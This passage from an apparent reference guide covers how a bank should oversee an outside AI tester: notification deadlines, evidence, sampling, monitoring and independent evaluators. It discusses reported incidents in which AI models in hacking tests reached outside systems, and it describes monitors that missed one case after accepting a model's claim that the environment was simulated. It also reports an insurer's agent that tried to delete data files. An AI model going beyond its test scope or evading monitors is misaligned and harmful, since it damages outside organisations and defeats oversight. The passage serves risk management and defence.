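| 72 hours (GDPR) | 24 hours | 6 hours | 42 hours |
| 4 hours (UK payment service providers) | 2 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour |

The assessment times are assumptions, and the bank should replace them with times measured in a rehearsal. A firm that needs 14 hours to assess an incident at a weekend has only seven left for its supplier under the 24-hour limit. The firm should calculate the time left for its supplier under each rule that applies, use the shortest, and keep some time in reserve.

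The supplier's time limit for telling the bank has to cover everyone who passes the news along. If the cloud company notices the problem first and takes all six hours it is allowed to tell the tester, the tester has seven of the 13 hours left. If two contracts each allow 24 hours, the bank could wait 48. The cloud company should phone the tester's shift leader and the bank's duty security officer at the same time, which also settles whom it calls at night.

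The calculation can't be applied directly to the UK's general rule or the American bank rule, because their time limits start after the firm has assessed the incident. Those limits leave time for drafting but don't cover the earlier stages. The firm has to choose its own target for the whole period, such as 24 hours from when the supplier detects the incident, and subtract from that.

### When a slow supplier doesn't make the bank late

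DORA's 24-hour period also starts later than the calculation assumes. It starts when the bank becomes aware of the incident, so any earlier delay by the tester usually doesn't count against the bank.

Suppose the contract only requires the tester to give notice "promptly", and the tester spends two days consulting its lawyers before phoning the bank at 13:00 on Thursday. The bank works at the same speed as before and reports to the supervisor at midnight, within both DORA limits. But the supervisor hears 59 hours after the tester detected the incident, compared with 12 hours in the first version. The shop hears on Thursday afternoon, after losing two days of orders.

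It makes sense to count a reporting deadline from when the bank learns of an incident, because a bank can't report what it doesn't know, and a deadline that expired before then would punish the bank without speeding up the report. But this rule gives a bank that negotiates for early notice from its suppliers an earlier deadline than a bank that doesn't. A supervisor can correct for this by asking why a contract allowed a supplier to give late notice, since the bank remains responsible for overseeing its suppliers.

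QA Financial reports that suppliers were linked to more than 40% of the incidents UK financial firms reported in 2025. New York's financial rules explicitly cover incidents at suppliers, but the reporting deadline starts to run only once the firm determines that one has occurred. The American bank rule requires service providers themselves to notify affected banks as soon as possible. That duty applies only to service disruptions of four hours or more, so it would not cover a test that attacked the wrong company without disrupting the service.

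A contract can close most of the gap if it says the following:

- The clock starts when anyone working for the tester or its subcontractors first suspects that the test has reached something outside its scope.
- The tester phones a named role at the bank within one hour, and sends a written account of what it knows within four.
- Someone reviews the records of every run within a day of its end.
- The tester answers for extra losses caused by a late call, up to an agreed amount.

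One hour is much stricter than the 13 hours the calculation allows because the bank needs the call to shut off the agent's access and warn the shop, which are both more urgent than the supervisor's report.

The daily review matters because even a strict notice clause has no effect until someone notices the incident. If Irregular and Anthropic had agreed on notice within one hour of first suspicion, that hour would have begun in late July for an incident in April. A company that runs thousands of long attacks would need automated monitors to pick out the suspicious ones, but two people could probably read the records of the bank's three-day test.

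### What early notice costs

The main objection to such short deadlines is that first accounts of incidents are often wrong. Anthropic's first search missed an incident, and its July account relied too heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. In September, Anthropic (2026) attributed both mistakes partly to its wish to disclose quickly.

Even so, the early disclosure did more good than harm. The July account correctly gave the basic facts the victims needed, including the open connection and the organisations affected. Its mistakes were about how complete the search was and about the model's state of mind. Anthropic could have reported the same facts on the same day and said that it didn't yet know why Claude had acted as it did.

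DORA's forms follow this division. In the first report, a firm must describe the incident and explain when and how it found out and why it considers the incident major. It must give the origin only "where available", and can leave the root cause for the final report. The Prudential Regulation Authority also expects a firm to work with the best data it has. The final report is usually due within 30 working days after the incident is resolved, but the regulator allows up to 60 if, for example, the firm is still waiting for a supplier to explain the cause. A tester can do the same by marking each statement in its first notice as confirmed or suspected, and saying when it will send the next one.

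Confidentiality is a more serious obstacle for a tester with several customers. The customers compete with each other, and the tester's contracts may forbid it to reveal that one of them has an unreleased model. But a warning rarely has to include those details. Irregular could tell a customer that a shared machine had an open internet connection without saying whose model had used it. An affected outsider needs to know which of its systems the model entered, when, and which passwords to change. The contract should state that confidentiality never prevents a warning to an affected outsider or a report to an authority, so that an engineer handling an incident at night doesn't have to interpret the clause alone.

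The outsider also benefits from confidentiality. Anthropic withheld most of its records in July to protect the organisations its models had attacked. Announcing an incident publicly before the victim has repaired its website can show other attackers where to look, so the private call to the victim should come first.

False alarms cost less than people tend to assume, at least between the tester and the bank. Suppose an unnecessary call costs €500 in staff time, and a day's delay in a real incident costs the shop €150,000. If an early call would prevent that whole loss, it is worth making whenever the chance of a real incident exceeds 1 in 300. In practice the threshold should be somewhat higher, because a call won't always prevent the loss and an officer who gets ten false alarms a night will stop taking them seriously.

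The same calculation doesn't justify calling the shop on a vague suspicion. A mistaken warning might make the shop close its order system unnecessarily, which could cost as much as the incident. The bank should first check that a message really left the test network, which takes minutes if the logs are available. Whether the bank must formally report to the supervisor depends on its own classification of the incident, and DORA's forms let a firm explain later that it has downgraded an incident from major.

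The person who answers may also doubt the call. Someone who phones a shop to say that a bank's AI has been sending it threatening messages, and then asks for whoever manages the passwords, sounds like a fraudster. The duty security officer should never ask the shop's staff for login details, and should invite them to ring back on the number listed on the bank's public website. If nobody at the shop answers, the officer can ask the national cyber incident team to pass on the warning.

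## What evidence a firm should demand from an AI tester or supplier

The duty security officer can tell the shop what happened only if the tester kept its records and the bank can read them. The bank also needs assurance before the test starts, meaning evidence that a control exists and works, gathered by someone able to check it. An engineer's word that the machines are isolated is not enough, because an engineer who has left a connection open by mistake will sincerely say the same thing.

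### Promises, certificates, records and direct tests

| Form of evidence | Example from the bank's test | What it can prove | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | A contract clause saying the machines can't reach the internet | What the tester owes the bank if the clause is false | That the machines can't reach the internet |
| Certificate | An auditor's statement that the tester follows a security standard | That the processes satisfied the auditor when it examined them | That anyone followed those processes this week |
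| Record | The firewall's log for Tuesday | Which connections the firewall saw, if the log is complete and unaltered | That no traffic went around the firewall |
| Direct test | The bank's engineer tries to load an outside web page from each machine | Whether that route was open at that moment | That other routes are closed, or that this one will stay closed |

People can treat an untested promise as fact, as Anthropic did when its prompts told Claude it had no internet access. Anthropic now wants prompts to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the test. If the network turns out to be open, the instruction still makes sense, but a false claim gives the model a reason to think a real website is part of the test.

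Certificates help rule out badly run companies. In a June 2026 consultation on AI in finance, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors financial risks that could spread across borders, gives the example of ISO/IEC 42001. A company can be certified against this AI management standard only after an outside audit. The FSB also warns that such tools are generally not tailored to finance. A bank that receives a certificate should ask which systems and dates it covers, because a tester's certificate may cover its head office but not the machines it rents.

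Trying to load an outside page from a network is the best test of whether it has internet access. If the page loads, the connection is certainly open. If it doesn't, the connection may be closed or the website may be down. The engineer should therefore try several addresses, and try the same ones from a machine that is supposed to have internet access. If the attempts from that machine also fail, the test doesn't show whether the network's connection is closed.

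### What Anthropic's first count says about spot checks

Reviewing a random sample of records is a common form of assurance. Before the July incidents, Anthropic watched some high-risk tests live but generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of records. In one example in the FSB's consultation, a financial firm monitors an AI agent "on a sampled basis". Sampling works well for common faults. If 1 in 20 of an agent's answers contains an error, a sample of 100 answers will almost certainly include at least one of them.

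Sampling is a poor way to find rare faults. Anthropic first counted six affected runs among 141,006. A random 1% sample has a 99% chance of missing any one of them, and about a 94% chance (0.99⁶) of missing all six.

For a sample containing a share f of all the runs, the general formula is:

Chance of including at least one affected run = 1 − (1 − f)⁶

Setting this to 95% gives (1 − f)⁶ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or about 0.393.

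| Share of runs read | Number of runs | Chance of including at least one affected run |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,410 | 6% |
| 5% | 7,050 | 26% |
| 10% | 14,101 | 47% |
| 25% | 35,252 | 82% |
| 39.3% | About 55,400 | 95% |

At ten minutes each, reading 55,400 records would take one person more than 9,000 hours, or over five years of full-time work. That many is enough only if the reader recognises every affected run. A reader who recognises only half of them would have to read about 79% of the records for the same 95% chance.

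The table also overstates how well sampling works, because a reviewer could find one affected run and still miss the worst one. The harmful package came from a single run, so a 1% sample had a 1% chance of including that run. To have a 95% chance of including all six runs, a reviewer would need to read about 99% of the records.

A sample also can't reveal problems in records outside the set it was drawn from. The January incident was in records that Anthropic's first search had missed, so even someone who read all 141,006 records from that search would apparently not have found it. A firm that receives a sample should therefore ask how the tester compiled the list it sampled from.

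Checking the network is more efficient because many runs share the same network set-up. Suppose the 141,006 runs used 200 set-ups, five of which had an open connection. A script that takes a minute to check each set-up would finish in under three and a half hours. It would find all five before the first run, including any where no model would have tried to use the internet.

The bank still needs to read records, because a network check can't show that an agent cheated or misunderstood its scope. It also can't find a flaw nobody knows about, like the one in OpenAI's package cache. For a test as small as the bank's, reading every record is practical and avoids the sampling problem.

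### Anthropic's changes by 31 August

Anthropic briefly stopped its own hacking tests after the incidents and restarted them with new controls. It built a monitor that looks for a model aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape it or unexpectedly getting internet access. The monitor blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal hacking tests to stronger isolation and began using unreleased models to look for weaknesses in that isolation.

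A search of records from Anthropic's recent internal tests found no case of a model breaking out of the isolation software. It found configuration errors that models had used, but none led to a break-in to an outside system. So Irregular wasn't alone in making configuration errors, and Anthropic was still fixing its own at the end of August.

Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a list of practices:

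- Tests run without internet access by default. The only outside connection is to the model itself, and the tester verifies this before every evaluation.
- Under close human supervision, the model first looks for weaknesses in the test environment, with instructions to stop and report if it finds a way out.
- The tester confirms that each challenge can be solved.
- Every prompt states the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network.
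- A monitor that knows the scope watches every run, and ends the run and alerts a person if the model leaves that scope.

If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester first check whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes outside its scope. Anthropic resumed its outside tests with these practices in place.

These practices address most of the known causes of the July incidents, but a tester's promise to follow them isn't evidence that it does. The published list calls for someone to verify the isolation, but it doesn't require that this be someone other than the person who configured it, or that the tester send Anthropic the result. A developer that adopts the list should add both requirements, or it may again rely on a check that nobody made.

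### Evidence before a test

The bank's security engineer should run the connection check instead of accepting a screenshot. The bank should keep the output, which should show the time, each machine, every address tried and the result. A bank without a suitable engineer can hire one from a company that has no other part in the test.

Making sure someone repeats the check after each change is harder. People tend to think their own change is too small to matter, but a late change caused the invented incident. An automatic check that must pass before each session starts avoids relying on anyone's judgement. It should cover email and account connections as well as web pages, since a machine cut off from the web can still send a message to a stranger.

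Some changes happen outside the test. Irregular points out that someone may register a real domain that matches a fictional company after engineers have checked the name, so it recommends reviewing each test again before every run.

The stop procedure needs a rehearsal too. If someone had typed Anthropic's stop command before the January test, they could have discovered that it was broken. In the bank's rehearsal, the duty security officer should order a stop during a harmless dummy test, preferably while the tester's senior staff are asleep. The bank should measure the time from the order to the last outgoing connection, including any email still waiting in a queue. If that takes 20 minutes, the bank knows roughly how much an agent could do after somebody decides to stop it.

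### Evidence during a test

Live monitoring can cover the network, the model's actions or its written reasoning. Anthropic tested several monitors against its three main incidents.

| Monitor | Result |
|---|---|
| New live monitor that can block actions | Caught the behaviour reliably |
| Misuse filters supplied with Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three incidents |
| Filter for dangerous actions in the coding product Claude Code | Would have blocked two of the three |
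| New monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards | Missed the harmful package but caught the others |

The last monitor failed because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. A network log avoids this problem because it records that a machine contacted an outside address, regardless of what the model believed about it. The good results also deserve some caution, because Anthropic built the live monitor after the incidents, which makes catching them easier than catching something new.

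The bank can check whether its tester's monitor works by deliberately triggering it. Without telling the analyst when, the bank's engineer tries to connect from a test machine to an unlisted address that the bank owns. The automatic rule should cut the connection, and the analyst should phone. If nobody has phoned after an hour, the bank has found a failure that a description of the monitoring system might not reveal.

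It should also ask for the alerts that people dismissed, with their reasons, because a monitor with a good detection rate is of little use if reviewers no longer trust its alerts. In its training work, Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, which left the tasks in use for longer.

### Evidence after a test

The tester should preserve all transcripts (the step-by-step records of what a model wrote and did) and network logs, and record a checksum for each file when the run ends so that later edits can be detected. Anthropic found the January incident in August. It could not have done so if it had deleted its records after 90 days, so a year seems a sensible minimum for keeping them.

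The bank also has to know that the set of transcripts is complete. It can check the number of transcripts against the number of runs the test program started and against the developer's usage records. If the developer charged for 412 sessions and the tester hands over 409 transcripts, someone has to explain the other three. These checks are easier if the bank has its own account with the developer.

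Before the test, the bank should settle what access investigators will have. Irregular wants companies to agree in advance on a framework for sharing transcripts, which is good advice even though Irregular is the company under investigation. The agreement should also let investigators speak to the engineers, because the transcripts may show that a connection was open but probably not why two companies believed it was closed.

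### METR's investigation

By 9 September Anthropic had signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents independently. Anthropic says METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and the two organisations can agree to extend it. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs.

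The eight weeks after that announcement ended on 4 November. METR doesn't appear to have published findings about the incidents by early December, so the most detailed account is still from the company whose models caused them.

METR has published two other reviews, both of Anthropic's August risk report, in which Anthropic assessed how dangerous its own models are. These reviews are separate from this investigation. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A bank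 that reads only a supplier's published report may therefore get too favourable a picture.

The other review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on extensive non-public data about how much AI was speeding up AI research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

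### Evaluators inside the developers

In October Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's, comparing them to the examiners that supervisors place inside large banks. Abdullahi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that the arrangement raises questions about independence and transparency. In mid-November OpenAI made agreements with four embedded assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Anthropic described its terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and OpenAI described its terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

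| Arrangement | What the evaluator can see | What the developer can do to the published text |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Block it or redact any part; Anthropic did neither |
| METR's November review of Anthropic | A private version of the report and extensive other data | Redact non-public information |
| METR staff embedded at Anthropic | Roughly what an employee can see | Require narrow redactions, but not block a report |
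| Anthropic's other evaluators | Less than METR | Restrict publication more than it can for METR |
| Assessors embedded at OpenAI | What falls within each one's agreed scope | Redact confidential information and request delays |

Under the terms for the November review, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. This protects readers, who can then tell whether anything is missing and roughly how much it matters. A bank can put the same clause in its contract with a tester.

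Embedded evaluators see far more of a developer than a bank will, so their reports are probably the best outside evidence a bank can get. But an evaluator at OpenAI can examine only what its agreed scope covers, and may never look at how OpenAI supervises outside testers. Before relying on a report, a bank should check whether the evaluator tested the control the bank cares about.

### The White House dates for outside auditors

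Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, the White House said on 3 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to the Reuters story *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments signed on 29 September. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains that the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, so the accord isn't limited to future systems.

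The companies must hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. Until then, each auditor and its client will have to decide for themselves what counts as a satisfactory control, and the early reports may be hard to compare. Irregular isn't among the six companies, so a bank can't assume that an auditor will examine its tester's network. When the first reports appear, the bank should find out whether the auditors tested controls or only read the policies describing them.

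### The Financial Stability Board's proposals

The FSB (2026) proposed 12 "sound practices" for financial firms that use AI. The last, on suppliers, tells firms to manage risks to performance, transparency, data quality, supply chains and business continuity. The June consultation recommends contracts with rights of access, audit and information, and accepts independent auditors and pooled audits. It also suggests using model cards, in which developers describe a model's data, uses and limits. But it says a model card may not explain how to connect the model safely to a bank's systems, and that connection is the source of the risk in the invented example.

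According to the consultation, a firm should add compensating controls when a supplier won't provide enough evidence. These could include more testing before launch, limiting the system to low-risk uses at first, or stricter human approval for certain actions. If these controls can't reduce the risk to an acceptable level, the firm may decide not to use the system.

The FSB also lists warranties and indemnities among the tools that can compensate for limited transparency. This seems too generous. An indemnity may repay the bank for a loss, but it is not evidence that the network is closed. A bank that accepts one in place of that evidence may miss a chance to prevent the loss.

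The consultation also proposes that firms assign the monitoring of an AI system after launch to staff who didn't help design or develop it. This supports separating the person who configures a system from the person who checks it. The proposal applies to the firm's own staff, but the reasoning is at least as strong for a supplier working to a deadline.

The FSB published the final version of its 12 practices on 15 October. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that this version kept all 12 and added material on AI agents, documentation, transparency and third-party risk. The practices remain voluntary, and smaller firms or lower-risk uses may need less. In one case study, a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate AI agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files.

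The final version also tells firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent needs human approval. It drops a June suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). Firms should instead recognise that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

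GFMA (2026), a trade association for large financial firms, broadly supported the draft practices but didn't want them to create prescriptive expectations for supervisors to enforce. It also asked the FSB to make clear that firms could build on their existing risk frameworks. This is reasonable for paperwork, because a bank gains little from a second supplier questionnaire about AI. It is a weaker argument against a specific technical check, which existing frameworks may not include.

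### What the evidence costs

Suppose the bank's engineer spends a day on connection checks, an analyst watches the test for three days, two people each spend two days reading the records, and the stop rehearsal takes half a day. That makes eight and a half days of work, or €6,800 at €800 a day. The invented incident cost the bank €600,000 before any reimbursement. The evidence would therefore pay for itself if it lowered the chance of such an incident by a little over one percentage point, without counting any benefit to the shop.

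A smaller firm that can't afford all of this should start with the connection check, which is cheap and prevents harm. The stop rehearsal comes next. Reading every record costs the most, but the firm can reduce that cost by testing for one day instead of three.

### Confidentiality and the checker's own security

Testers and developers have good reasons to keep some evidence private. Transcripts of hacking tests can contain working attack methods, and those from an unreleased model may reveal a developer's plans. But the evidence a bank needs most is rarely sensitive. For example, a list of machines that could not reach the internet when tested reveals almost nothing about a model. A tester that withholds such a list as confidential should have to explain what the list would reveal.

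The bank can send someone to read more sensitive records on the tester's premises, or have an independent expert read them and report the conclusions. This should rarely be necessary in the bank's own test, because the customer records are invented and the agent belongs to the bank.

Every additional copy of the evidence has to be protected, and attackers also target the checker's systems. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May it saw attackers probing its systems and trying, without success, to reach internal data through a service it had exposed by accident. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both events as near-misses and spent more on security. A bank should give its checker only the access the work requires, and cancel that access when the work ends.

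At the end of August, METR also reported that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of AI agents hacking third parties. This is somewhat reassuring, but a first scan can miss incidents.

### When the firm pays its checker

The bank wants to launch its agent, and it chooses and pays the checker who might recommend a delay. The checker may hope for more work next year, and even an honest checker can look less hard when they want to please a client. The problem is worse for the bank if the tester pays for its own certificate, because the tester picks the auditor and may show the bank only the successful result.

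An evaluator that depends on a company for access, like one that depends on it for money, can have a reason to stay on good terms with it. For example, METR needs Anthropic's permission to continue its investigation of the four incidents past eight weeks, although Anthropic has said it will agree.

Assessors also have an interest in concluding that assurance is necessary. EthicAI's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a response to the FSB's consultation, describes a gap between what organisations attest to and what assessors observe. EthicAI sells independent assessments and would benefit if firms worried about that gap, but it may still be right. Irregular's open connection is a good example of such a gap.

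The bank can reduce these conflicts by fixing the fee in advance and paying it whatever the result. Its internal audit team, not the team launching the agent, should hire the checker and receive the report first. The checker shouldn't also sell the repairs. The bank can ask how often clients have failed the checker's tests, because a checker that has examined 200 companies and never found a serious fault probably isn't testing thoroughly.

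Evidence that someone else can reproduce is better protection than any of these rules. If the checker hands over its script, an engineer from the tester, the bank or its supervisor can rerun it in a few minutes, and whether the page loads won't depend on who paid for the first run. An opinion that the tester has "a mature security culture" is much harder to reproduce, so the bank should give it less weight.

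### Who does what in the bank's test

The division of work below is this reference's own proposal for the invented example. No law or supervisor prescribes it.

| Task | Who does it | Evidence the bank keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Configure | The tester's engineers set the network rules on the cloud company's machines | The settings, with the date and author of each change |
| Verify | The bank's security engineer tries to connect from every machine, before the first run and after each change | The output of every check, including the attempts that were meant to succeed |
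| Approve | The bank's head of security signs for outbound access. The tester can veto it, and so can the developer if the bank wants any connection beyond the model service | The signed approval record |
| Monitor | An automatic rule cuts unlisted connections, and a named analyst at the tester watches the runs. Alerts also go to the bank | The network log, all alerts including dismissed ones, and the result of the bank's deliberate attempt |
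| Stop | The tester's shift leader or the bank's duty security officer, each acting alone | The time the rehearsal took, from the order to the last connection |
| Notify | The tester phones the bank within an hour of first suspicion. The bank's duty security officer phones the affected outsider, and the bank tells its supervisor, the data protection authority and customers where the law requires it | The time of each call and a copy of each written notice |

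Before the test begins, the bank should replace every job title with a person's name, a phone number and a deputy. If neither the person nor the deputy is available on Monday morning, the bank should delay the test until one of them is.

The developer has few tasks in this table, but in a test of an unreleased model it would take over most of the bank's, including verification. If the bank rents the machines and sets the rules itself, the bank and the tester swap the first two tasks, and the bank should ask for the tester's output in the same form.
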